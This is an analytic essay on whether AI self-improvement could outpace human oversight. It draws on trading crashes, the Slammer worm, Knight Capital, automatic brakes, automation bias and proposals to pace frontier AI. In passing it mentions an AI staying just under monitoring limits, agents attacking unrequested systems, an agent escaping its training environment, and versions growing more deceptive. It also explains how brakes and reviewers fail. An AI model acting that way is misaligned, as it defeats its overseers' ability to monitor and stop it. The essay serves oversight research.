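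A rule that applied to everyone would remove much of the advantage of going first. *Comprehension Audits* describes a proposal by Lifland and others for a mandatory delay before a company may use a new model for AI research. With a 30-day delay, a loop that depended on new models could complete at most twelve cycles a year, so a company would gain much less by removing an approval step that takes an hour.

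### What people would have to hand over

Before an AI could go round the whole loop without waiting for anyone, it would need:

- **A definition of "better".** People would have to fix the aim in advance or let the AI revise it. A fixed aim can be a bad one, and after thousands of cycles a small mistake in it could matter a great deal.
- **Control of the computing power.** The AI would have to be free to move chips from one project to another. For anything beyond the existing machines, it would also need the authority to spend money, and then it would have to wait for delivery.
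- **The right to start and stop training runs**, including the billion-dollar ones, and to repair them when they go wrong.
- **The final word on evaluations.** Automatic tests would need pass marks that people had set beforehand, or else the AI would judge for itself whether its successor was good and safe enough.
- **The power to put a new model to work.** Each successor would start on the next cycle at once, with all the access to computers and code that its predecessor had.
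- **Control over its own permissions**, if the work ever called for something not yet on the list of permitted actions.
- **The response to alarms.** At Anthropic, somebody reads about 50 flagged records a week. In a closed loop, the monitor would have to deal with them, or the AI would have to carry on while they waited.

A company could hand these seven over to AI one at a time, each for a sensible reason, without ever deciding to remove people from the process entirely. It could also hand over six and gain little speed, because the AI would still have to wait for a person at the seventh. The company would then be under more pressure to give up the last approval than it had been to give up the first.

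An AI can help build its successor without being released to the public. Customers could go on using an older model, so AI development could become fully automated without any visible change in the products. Unreleased models already make AI progress harder to follow from outside. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump in progress followed by a return to the old pace, and that the continuing acceleration appears only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

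## Trading crashes and computer worms that outran their supervisors

Other industries took people out of fast automated processes long before AI companies began to. On stock exchanges, trading programs react to one another's trades within thousandths of a second. Computer worms are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without anyone approving each copy. Both have run out of control, so people already have some experience of supervising processes that run faster than they can react. This supervision has often gone badly, though slow human reactions were rarely the main reason.

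### Price crashes shorter than a second

The fastest of these loops are in stock markets. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They defined a crash as a fall of more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds, with at least ten downticks and no uptick between them, and a spike as the equivalent rise. They found 18,520 events, an average of at least twelve per trading day. The two they illustrate each lasted 25 milliseconds, a tenth of the time a person needs to press a button.

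The sizes of the events lasting longer than a second follow a power law, a statistical pattern that slower price movements also follow. When Johnson and colleagues included shorter events, the pattern broke down at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes. They point out that a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realize that her king is in checkmate. They conclude that machines alone drive price movements faster than this, and that people also influence the slower ones.

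Their explanation is that the machines crowd into the same strategies. In their model, each trader looks at the last m price movements and uses whichever of its strategies has done best recently. Its trades move the price, which changes which strategies look best. There are 2^(m+1) strategies, so if traders look at only three movements, there are 16. When strategies outnumber traders, most traders act differently and their orders largely cancel out. The typical price swing then grows with √N, where N is the number of traders. When traders outnumber strategies, many of them buy or sell at the same moment, and the swing grows with N. A hundred times as many traders would then make the swings a hundred times larger, rather than ten times larger. Programs that act in milliseconds have to use simple strategies, which makes crowding likely.

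A crash in the model can reverse by itself, because the crowd may start buying next. Johnson and colleagues think the rebound in real markets probably came from automatic exchange rules or from other programs that took advantage of the low price. People could only wait for the crash to finish.

Most of these events, however, probably did not involve a loop. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, found that large market orders were the main cause of at least 60% of the events they studied. A market order is an instruction to buy or sell immediately at whatever price is available. A large one can use up all the offers near the current price and then fill at much worse prices, without any other trader reacting. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, also conclude that liquidity, the supply of offers waiting to trade,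 is the dominant factor, and they find similar patterns in different years. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) attributes the crashes to US trading rules and the splitting of trade between many exchanges.

Johnson and colleagues allowed for other explanations, and said that choosing between them might require data on who made each trade. Their count is good evidence that prices can crash before anyone can respond, but much weaker evidence that machines drive one another out of control. The rebound isn't dependable either, since Braun and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of prices had recovered completely after the next 100 trades.

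### A worm that doubled every 8.5 seconds

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, was certainly a loop. It began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. Each infected machine sent copies of the worm to internet addresses chosen at random, and any vulnerable machine that received one started sending copies too. This kind of growth follows the equation

dN/dt = kN(1 − N/M)

where N is the number of infected machines, M is the number that the worm can infect and k sets the pace. While N is small, the last factor is close to 1, and the equation is the same as the one for Yudkowsky's bond with reinvested returns.

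*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, a growth rate k of about 0.08 per second. At that pace, one infected machine would become 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes. The worm infected at least 75,000 machines, and it reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It carried no instructions to do damage, but its traffic alone put cash machines out of action and caused airlines to cancel flights.

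The worm was so small that a machine with a common type of connection could send a copy in about 32 microseconds. Yet the number of infected machines took 8.5 seconds to double, about 260,000 times as long. This was partly because connections were often slower or busier, so the average infected machine sent only about 4,000 copies a second. The main reason was that nearly every copy went to an address without a vulnerable machine. Only about one in 57,000 of the internet's roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses had one. An infected machine therefore needed about 14 seconds to find its first vulnerable machine, which gives a doubling time of about ten seconds, close to the measured one. Karpathy's agent wasted most of its experiments in a similar way.

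The worm's copies then filled the networks they were travelling on, which slowed its spread. If 75,000 machines had each kept sending 4,000 copies a second, the total would have been 300 million a second. The measured total peaked after about three minutes at a little over 55 million a second. The worm was also running out of machines to infect.

Each doubling took 34 times as long as a human reaction, so a person watching a graph of the infections could easily have seen it rise. But somebody had to identify the traffic, decide to block it and get thousands of separate networks to do the same. Many sites were blocking it within an hour. Moore and colleagues call this response quick, and conditions were ideal, because the traffic was easy to recognize and blocking it disrupted very little else. They found that the blocking relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because nearly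 every vulnerable machine was already infected. They concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic.

But people had a good chance to stop Slammer before it spread. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw about six months earlier, and the worm couldn't infect patched machines.

### The Flash Crash and the five-second pause

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, with the Dow Jones index down about 9% at its lowest point. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a report on the crash that September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length and adds a study of every trade in the market where the report says the crash began.

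That market was for the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". Heavier trading therefore made it sell faster, even if collapsing prices were causing that trading.

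This feedback is weak unless other traders strengthen it. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to x trades within a minute, counting its own sale. The program then responds by selling 0.09x more contracts, so each sale leads to more than one further sale only if x is above about 11. Buyers would have to resell quickly, and many did. The combined net holdings of traders who buy in order to resell the same day never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so they couldn't absorb anything like the program's 75,000. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the fastest of these traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days, so the crash didn't require their programs to malfunction.

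Stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if a price falls below a certain level, created a second feedback loop. The resulting sale pushes the price lower, which can trigger the next stop order.

By 2:45:28 the selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 more, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic brake stopped trading. An automatic brake is a rule people set in advance to halt or slow a process at machine speed when a measured quantity crosses a limit. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) had programmed this one to act when a chain of stop orders would otherwise move the E-mini by more than six index points, or about half a percent. For five seconds traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. The exchange then set a new price by auction, as it does each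 morning.

Trading resumed at 2:45:33. Prices steadied and soon began to rise, even though the selling program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell. We can't know what would have happened without the pause, but the timing is strong evidence that it helped. The pause lasted five seconds, which is long enough for a very alert trader to place an order and a very long time for a trading program, and it didn't depend on anyone understanding the crash.

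The brake covered only the Chicago market. Many shares and funds on other exchanges kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 of them went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

People had more than 13 minutes to intervene before the pause. The fund company could presumably have switched off its program at any point, but its staff would have had to realize that their sale, ordinary except for its size, was helping to drain the whole market of buyers.

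### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had longer to react and did worse. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble began with an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted from its order router, the program that splits large customer orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The router has to stop once it has bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter used to stop the old function, and didn't test whether the function still worked.

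In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers that ran Knight's order router and missed the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August, customer orders meant for the new software set off an old function on that server. The function sent order after order without counting how many had gone through. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received this information.

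Knight's router kept trading because it was missing the feedback that should have stopped it. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into four million trades, about 1,500 a second. The rate stayed roughly steady, whereas Slammer's infections had multiplied. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million on them, or about $170,000 for each second it spent trying to find the fault.

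Knight's staff had the time and the means to stop it. Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails that named the router and an error in it. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw huge positions building up in one account but couldn't quickly tell where they came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits for each account, gave no automatic warnings and fell behind when trading was heavy.

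The technicians then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. Knight had no clear instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting it would have stopped the losses from growing even before anyone knew the cause.

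An automatic cutoff would probably have saved the company. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. At their average rate of growth, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. A US rule adopted in 2010 already required brokers to have automatic limits of this kind. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under that rule (SEC, 2013).

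### How good is the comparison?

None of these systems became more capable as it ran. The last copy of Slammer was the same 376 bytes as the first, and Knight's router was no better at trading after four million trades than after one. A trading program or a worm can repeat the same actions at machine speed because it doesn't have to devise an improvement, test it or train a successor, which are the slow parts of self-improvement. So these cases provide no evidence that intelligence could grow in seconds, let alone microseconds.

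These incidents support the claim that a fast process can outrun the people supervising it, even when it is far slower than a microsecond loop. Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes, or about 10,800 human reaction times, and at least one of their attempts to fix the problem made it worse. They could see that something was wrong long before they knew what it was. An AI company could be in the same position during a takeoff that lasted an afternoon.

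Slammer more closely resembles one part of a takeoff, an AI spreading to more machines. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. At its early pace, Slammer would have spread that much in under two minutes. But the worm was tiny enough to send in 32 microseconds over a connection that would take about 22 hours to send a terabyte of model weights. Better connections would shorten this a great deal, but the receiving machines would also have to be powerful enough to run the model, and very few of the machines Slammer infected could have run it.

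The comparison may also be too reassuring, because none of the software in these cases acted to avoid being stopped. Slammer was noticeable because of the traffic it produced. Moore and colleagues estimate that if it had spread for only ten minutes and then stopped sending traffic, people might have needed hours or days just to identify the attack. A capable AI might also learn where the limits were and stay under them, which no worm or order router in these cases could do.

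Sandberg describes the general problem in terms of control. A system stays stable when its controller reacts faster than it does, but a controller that reacts too slowly corrects for a situation that has already changed, like someone oversteering a boat. On this account, the length of a cycle matters only relative to the time the controller takes to notice a problem and act. Knight's controllers were people relying on a slow, incomplete screen, while the E-mini's was a rule that took effect without anyone having to decide.

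### Market brakes since 2010

In June 2010, weeks after the Flash Crash of 6 May, the SEC approved a rule requiring every US exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). This dealt with one of the problems of the crash, that trading paused in one place and carried on in others. Regulators later replaced the rule with moving price bands, which block trades too far from a share's recent price and trigger a pause if the price stays at the edge of its band.

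Market-wide circuit breakers now trigger on smaller falls than they did in 2010. The broker E*TRADE explains that trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. Both halts apply only before 3:25 p.m., but a 20% fall at any time closes the market for the day. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* says that its stock-index contracts follow the same three levels during the day. At night, trading in them pauses for two minutes after a 3.5% move within an hour.

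CME also has a mechanism called Velocity Logic, which pauses trading in a contract when its price moves "too far, too fast" (Databento, *Market Halts, Volatility Interrupts, and Price Bands*, 2025). According to CQG's *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic*, it also pauses the options linked to that contract, which resume a few seconds after the contract does.

How long a pause should last depends on what it is for. A few seconds let trading programs replace missing orders, while 15 minutes let people read the news and call one another. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second pause in the Flash Crash had worked well but could be too short if major news broke at the same time.

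The 15-minute brakes had their hardest test in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days, and trading stopped and restarted each time as planned. On three of those days the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. The brakes hadn't failed, because investors had good reason to sell and a pause could only give them time to think first.

Some trading halts have caused problems of their own. On 24 August 2015, the rules for individual securities paused trading nearly 1,300 times. Many of the pauses were in funds that hold a basket of shares, and such a fund is hard to price when some of its shares aren't trading. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide halts triggered by falls of 5% and 7%. They closed the market early on two of the first four trading days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and the regulator then suspended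 the halts. One likely reason for the early closures is that investors hurried to sell before they were locked in as prices neared a limit, which pushed prices down further.

Sudden crashes have also continued in markets that the new share-trading rules don't cover. They hit US government bonds in October 2014, the British pound in 2016 and the Japanese yen in 2019. According to *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*, the official report on the bond market's swing found no "clear, single cause".

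Sandberg warns that a brake stops the events its designers described in advance but may let anything else through, which can create a false sense of security. The 25-millisecond crashes are an example, since a fall of 0.8% is far too small to trigger a rule that requires a 10% move. The five-minute rule for individual shares was in force in August 2012, but it didn't stop Knight's router either. Prices of 37 shares moved by more than 10% that morning while Knight was doing most of the trading in them, but a change that size spread over 45 minutes need not trigger a rule that covers only five minutes. Comparing the number of orders leaving the router with the number going in would have revealed the fault, but Knight had no automatic check for this. Market regulators can at least agree that prices are worth measuring, while anyone designing such a brake for AI would first have to find something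 equally informative to measure.

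## Whether speed takes the decision away from people

The brake that paused the Chicago market in 2010 acted faster than any trader could have, but it carried out a decision that people had made in advance. A process can therefore be too fast for people to interrupt and still do what they wanted. The last step in the argument for a microsecond takeoff is that it would bypass human judgement because nobody could act in time, but this does not follow from speed alone.

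Sandberg describes several ways to lose control of a fast system. The people in charge may be unable to follow what it is doing, or to work out a response before the situation changes again. A system can also misbehave as a whole even though each of its parts works properly, and Sandberg suggests that a hard takeoff may be the most extreme example. Faster human reactions would help only where slow reactions were the problem. If every part of a self-improvement loop did its job and the result was still unwanted, even a supervisor who could react in a nanosecond might see nothing wrong.

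### Decisions made before the loop starts

One objection is that people would already have used their judgement when they built the system, paid for the computers, set the aim and started the loop. Societies govern most fast activities in this way. Sandberg points out that constitutions change slowly, laws faster and policies faster still, so slow decisions set the limits for quick ones. A traffic warden can write a parking ticket in a minute without reconsidering whether there should be parking laws.

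But agreeing to a process is different from judging its results. The fund company in the Flash Crash had decided to sell regardless of price, but not to sell into a market that was running out of buyers. In a self-improvement loop, this gap can grow with every cycle, because the people who started the loop examined only the first version. Sandberg adds that choosing early has a drawback when nobody can undo the choice, since people will probably know more later.

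The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) offer a test for such cases in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They wanted to know when people still control a machine that acts without them, especially a weapon. They set two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour has to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
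- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or running the system has to understand what it can do and recognize their own moral responsibility for the results.

Neither condition requires that anyone be able to intervene at the moment of action. An airbag seems to meet both. It inflates in a crash but not when the car hits a pothole, as its designers intended, and they understand it well enough to answer for it. The program that looks for a shorter way to sort five numbers also meets both, even though it completes dozens of cycles in a microsecond.

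A loop that made a general AI more capable would have more trouble meeting the two conditions. Suppose a new version scored higher on every test but was also more willing to deceive its users. The people who started the loop would see that as a reason to stop, but a loop that responded only to test scores would continue, so it would fail the tracking condition. After enough cycles, there might also be nobody who understood what the system could do, and the loop would then fail the tracing condition too.

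Both failures could happen as easily over ten years as in a millisecond, but over ten years people could study each new version and correct the aim. On this account, speed alone doesn't end human control, but it leaves people no time to restore it.

### Brakes and plans made in advance

People can also decide beforehand what to do if something goes wrong. Sandberg mentions Japan's earthquake warning system, which detects an earthquake and shuts down trains before the wave reaches them, without anyone having to decide at the time. For takeoffs of intermediate speed, when people could act but not think deeply, he recommends "cached" actions, which are planned in advance and can be started quickly.

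An automatic response can work at machine speed. A data centre could halt a training run as soon as a measured quantity crossed a limit, and the people in charge could then take a week to decide what to do next, even if the system had been improving itself in microseconds. Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that any containment would have to be in place before a fast takeoff, because no operator could reduce a running system's intelligence faster than the system was improving itself.

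A brake only helps if it measures the right thing. According to Sandberg, the measured quantity should cross its limit whenever there is trouble and at no other time. Otherwise, the brake will give false alarms or miss real trouble. Even sensible measures can miss some trouble. For example, prices and trading volumes may look normal while shares that used to move separately start moving together, which can be an early sign of a wider crisis.

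False alarms also become more frequent as a loop gets faster. Suppose a brake wrongly detects trouble once in every million cycles. If each cycle takes a month, a false alarm occurs about once every 83,000 years. If each takes a microsecond, one occurs every second, and the operators would soon have to raise the limit or switch off the brake.

A brake that measures capability can't act before the test is finished, either. Telling a 60% success rate from a 61% one can take some 19,000 trial tasks per version. Waiting for the result slows every cycle of the loop, but if the loop continues without it, the result describes a version that the AI may have replaced long ago.

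The simplest brake stops the loop after a fixed number of cycles, or a fixed amount of computing, so that people can look at the result. It doesn't require anyone to measure intelligence or predict what trouble would look like. But most of the stops would be unnecessary delays, and a company in a race would be tempted to space them increasingly far apart.

### Who controls the chips and the power

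A self-improvement loop runs on machines that somebody owns. People decide whether to buy more chips, connect more power, spend more money or release a new model, and each decision takes them far longer than a microsecond.

Luuk used a simulation to estimate how much such controls would slow a very capable AI. A simulated agent tests ideas one at a time, and most of them are useless. With probability β it picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a share r of the ideas would help, the chance that its next pick is a good one is

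π = β + (1 − β)r

Here β stands for the agent's intelligence. If one idea in ten is good, an agent with β = 0.9 picks a good one 91% of the time, and an agent with β = 0.1 picks one 19% of the time. The more intelligent agent therefore progresses 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage can't exceed a factor of nine, the ratio of the two values of β, because choosing better ideas doesn't make any test quicker.

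When all the work was digital and the tests were quick, the cleverer agent finished 8.6 times sooner. When ten of the hundred possible improvements also needed authorization, its advantage fell to 2.8 times. Luuk concludes that approvals slow down a superintelligent agent disproportionately, because it wastes so little time elsewhere. The arithmetic is sound and similar to that for the hour of approval in a ten-hour cycle. But the simulation doesn't test self-improvement, since each agent's β stays constant. The controls also work by assumption, because the agents have no way to proceed without authorization.

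A more basic reply is that gains in software may not need any of these approvals. A company that already owned a data centre could let an AI improve its programs there for months without buying more chips. By Forethought's rough estimates, software alone might make training a trillion times more efficient. Luuk accepts that purely digital work is the main exception to his argument. He proposes to "put physics in the loop", for example by requiring physical keys, or approval from several people, before a system can take a critical action.

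The reply is right about new purchases, but the existing data centre still needs electricity, and its owner can cut the power. Other governments might also intervene. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists options from cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. All of these would come too late if the takeoff lasted a tenth of a second, because somebody would have to notice it first. If the takeoff consisted of training runs that each lasted weeks, the owner would have many chances to stop it.

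An AI that became superhuman in a microsecond would at first have only the access to money, laboratories and other computers that it had before. What it could do next would depend on both its new abilities and the access people had already given it. Luuk therefore wants companies to limit what AI systems are permitted to do, however intelligent the systems are. This is good advice for any speed of takeoff, but companies that want an AI to do all their research will have to give it a great deal of access.

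### Whether slow cycles give enough warning

If cycles have to shrink from months to microseconds, people should be able to see it happening, but Ord shows why the signs could be hard to interpret. Whether growth has a singularity depends on how progress responds to capability at every level, up to infinity, and measurements cover only a limited range. Slow growth at one stage can be followed by extreme growth at the next, or the reverse.

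Suppose two AI projects have each grown in capability from 1 to 100 in 0.99 years, following the equation dA/dt = A². In the first, the equation continues to hold, and capability reaches infinity 3.65 days later. In the second, the cycles have reached their minimum length, so growth becomes exponential at the rate it has just reached, and capability is 272 after the same 3.65 days. Measurements taken during the first 0.99 years would have been the same for both projects.

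Accelerating growth doesn't settle the question either. Suppose an AI's capability rises by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Ord notes that this is faster than exponential growth but doesn't lead to a singularity. If the pattern continued, capability would still be about 310 times higher after a year.

Real measurements are much rougher than these. Ord warns that when a loop is close to the border between two kinds of growth, noisy data will hardly ever show which kind it is. The data may also be getting worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

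Still, people don't need to prove that an explosion is under way before they slow down. A government faced with 310-fold growth in a year would have reason enough to act, whatever the curve did in the long run. Ord treats stronger-than-proportional returns as limited evidence for an explosion, and recommends also looking at how quickly cycles are getting shorter and how much shorter they could get.

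Some people have already responded to the warning signs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build AI. This is one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. The other is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September, after an agent escaped from its training environment. Slow cycles gave people time to stop in that case, but they were responding to a visible accident rather than a measurement of growth.

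### An approver who can't follow the work

A company could also require a person to approve each cycle before it starts. As long as that requirement is really enforced, machine speed alone can't take the decision from her, but it can make her decision much less informed.

Piper imagines two years of research being finished in two weeks. The work would arrive 52 times as fast, so a company that wanted to check it as thoroughly as before would need 52 times as many reviewers. Sandberg sees a milder version of this problem in drone pilots. As the rest of the system gets faster, the pilot becomes its slowest part, but making a morally responsible decision takes time. People may then blame the pilot both for being slow and for choosing badly.

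Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily, suggest that hurried human approval would often fail to catch an AI's mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flying task. All had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it.

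Experts do better, but not by enough to be reassuring. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
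| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These doctors could see the whole scan, and the most experienced had spent years learning to read such scans. A person approving a new AI system might see only a small sample of its behaviour, and nobody has years of experience with systems more capable than people.

Suppose one new version in a hundred has a serious fault, the AI's report recommends it anyway, and the reviewer misses such faults as often as the most experienced radiologists did. Over a hundred cycles, the chance that at least one faulty version gets through is about 42%, compared with 63% without a reviewer. Those hundred cycles would take more than eight years at one a month, but only about four days at one an hour.

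Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) tested two obvious remedies, training and a second reviewer, in *Automation bias and errors*. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but they still missed events that the machine did not flag. Crews of two made both kinds of mistake as often as people working alone. Having reviewers reach their own conclusions before they see the machine's would probably help more, but they would not have time to do this in a fast loop.

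### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use, which means more than having a person present. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely with a button or something similar. They should also remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

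If a loop finished in a tenth of a second, a stop button would technically satisfy that list but would hardly meet the requirement that oversight be effective. The experiments also suggest that being aware of automation bias solves only part of the problem.

Article 14 would probably not apply to a self-improvement loop inside an AI company, though. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and policing, but not AI research, and the Act largely exempts research and development done before a product reaches the market. Its separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models require companies to assess and reduce serious risks, but don't require a person to approve each step. Even for the uses it covers, Article 14 doesn't apply until December 2027.

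### How long it takes people to act

People could lose their say over AI development even if no cycle of self-improvement came close to a microsecond. Sandberg compares the problem to running an empire. If a rebellious province can raise an army before the capital's troops arrive, the capital will lose the province. Any organization faces a similar risk when a problem grows faster than its leaders can notice, understand and respond to it. Empires dealt with this by letting local governors act on their own, which meant trusting them.

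Progress wouldn't have to speed up much to take the decision away from people. Ord's tenfold speed-up, which fits a decade of progress into each year, doesn't require an explosion in the mathematical sense. The table shows how much progress would happen while various people and institutions acted, based on how long they have taken in the past.

| Who acts | What they did | Time taken | Progress in that time at ten times the human pace |
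|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Knight Capital's staff stopped their faulty trading system | 45 minutes | 7.5 hours |
| A company's board | OpenAI dismissed its chief executive in 2023 and agreed to take him back | About 5 days | 7 weeks |
| A regulator in a hurry | Italy's data protection authority ordered limits on ChatGPT after a data leak in 2023 | 10 days | 3 months |
| A regulator making a rule | The SEC approved trading pauses for individual shares after the Flash Crash | 5 weeks | About a year |
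| A legislature in a crisis | The US Congress passed a bank rescue plan in 2008 | 2 weeks | 5 months |
| A legislature in normal times | The European Union proposed, negotiated and enacted the AI Act | 3 years and 3 months | 33 years |

A tenfold speed-up in AI progress would barely affect an operator who can switch off a machine within the hour. But in the time Europe took to write one law, AI would make about 33 years' worth of progress at the original pace. Even if progress only doubled in speed, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, AI would make six and a half years' worth in that time. Faster progress would therefore shift decisions from legislatures to company staff long before it shifted them from staff to machines.

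Legislatures can move quickly if somebody has drafted a plan in advance. US Treasury officials sketched a bank rescue called "break the glass" in the spring of 2008, months before Congress needed one. This was a cached action in Sandberg's sense, though they still had to change it a good deal when the crisis came.

Nuclear weapons show that people can have little time to think even when they have prepared. Sandberg notes that a missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, just long enough for the two governments to talk by telephone. Between Islamabad and Delhi it takes about five minutes. That is 300 million microseconds, but if someone launched a missile by accident, both governments would still have hardly any time to discuss what to do.

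### Publishing cycle times and limiting speed

Most proposals for dealing with this aim to slow AI development or make its pace easier to see. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their cycle times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can grade. If each cycle took half as long as the one before, the latest cycle time would roughly equal the time left before cycles became too short for anyone to respond.

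Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people and monitors oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These are useful, but none of them measures how long each development cycle takes. A company could report that AI leads half its research without revealing whether a new model takes three months or three weeks.

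Ord also lists possible restrictions, including compulsory pauses at certain levels of capability and a limit on how much capability may rise each month. Such a limit would need an agreed scale, and Ord's discussion of chess shows how much the choice of scale matters. Suppose a chess program rated 2,800 gains 100 points in a year on the standard Elo scale. Its rating has risen by less than 4%, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen by 78%. A limit of 10% a year would allow this progress if it applied to the rating but forbid it if it applied to the odds.

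Sandberg points out that governments can impose speed limits, such as the delays proposed for stock exchanges to restrain high-speed trading. A minimum time between new models would be a similar limit, and much easier to define than a limit on capability, because people agree on how to measure time.

Amodei proposes slowing down in three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so that the evaluators could check whether it kept its promises. Anthropic has committed to this step without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei says some kinds of cooperation between companies face legal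 obstacles and would need government support.

He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to make AI safer. He also admits that he saw little point in a pause in 2023, because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them.

### Limits on how capable AI may become

OpenAI's leaders want to limit capability directly. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 23 November that Jakub Pachocki had suggested this, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, developed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, but to pass each one, a company would have to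 show that it had adequate safeguards.

Their reasoning is close to the tracing condition. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even with a perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what AI systems do.

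OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If a text has N tokens, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, the perplexity is

P = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gives each correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. The pretraining loss is the average inside the brackets, including the minus sign. Computers calculate this loss throughout a training run, so a limit on it could work as an automatic brake.

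Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal but doubted that loss would work well as a limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". He points out that loss doesn't measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

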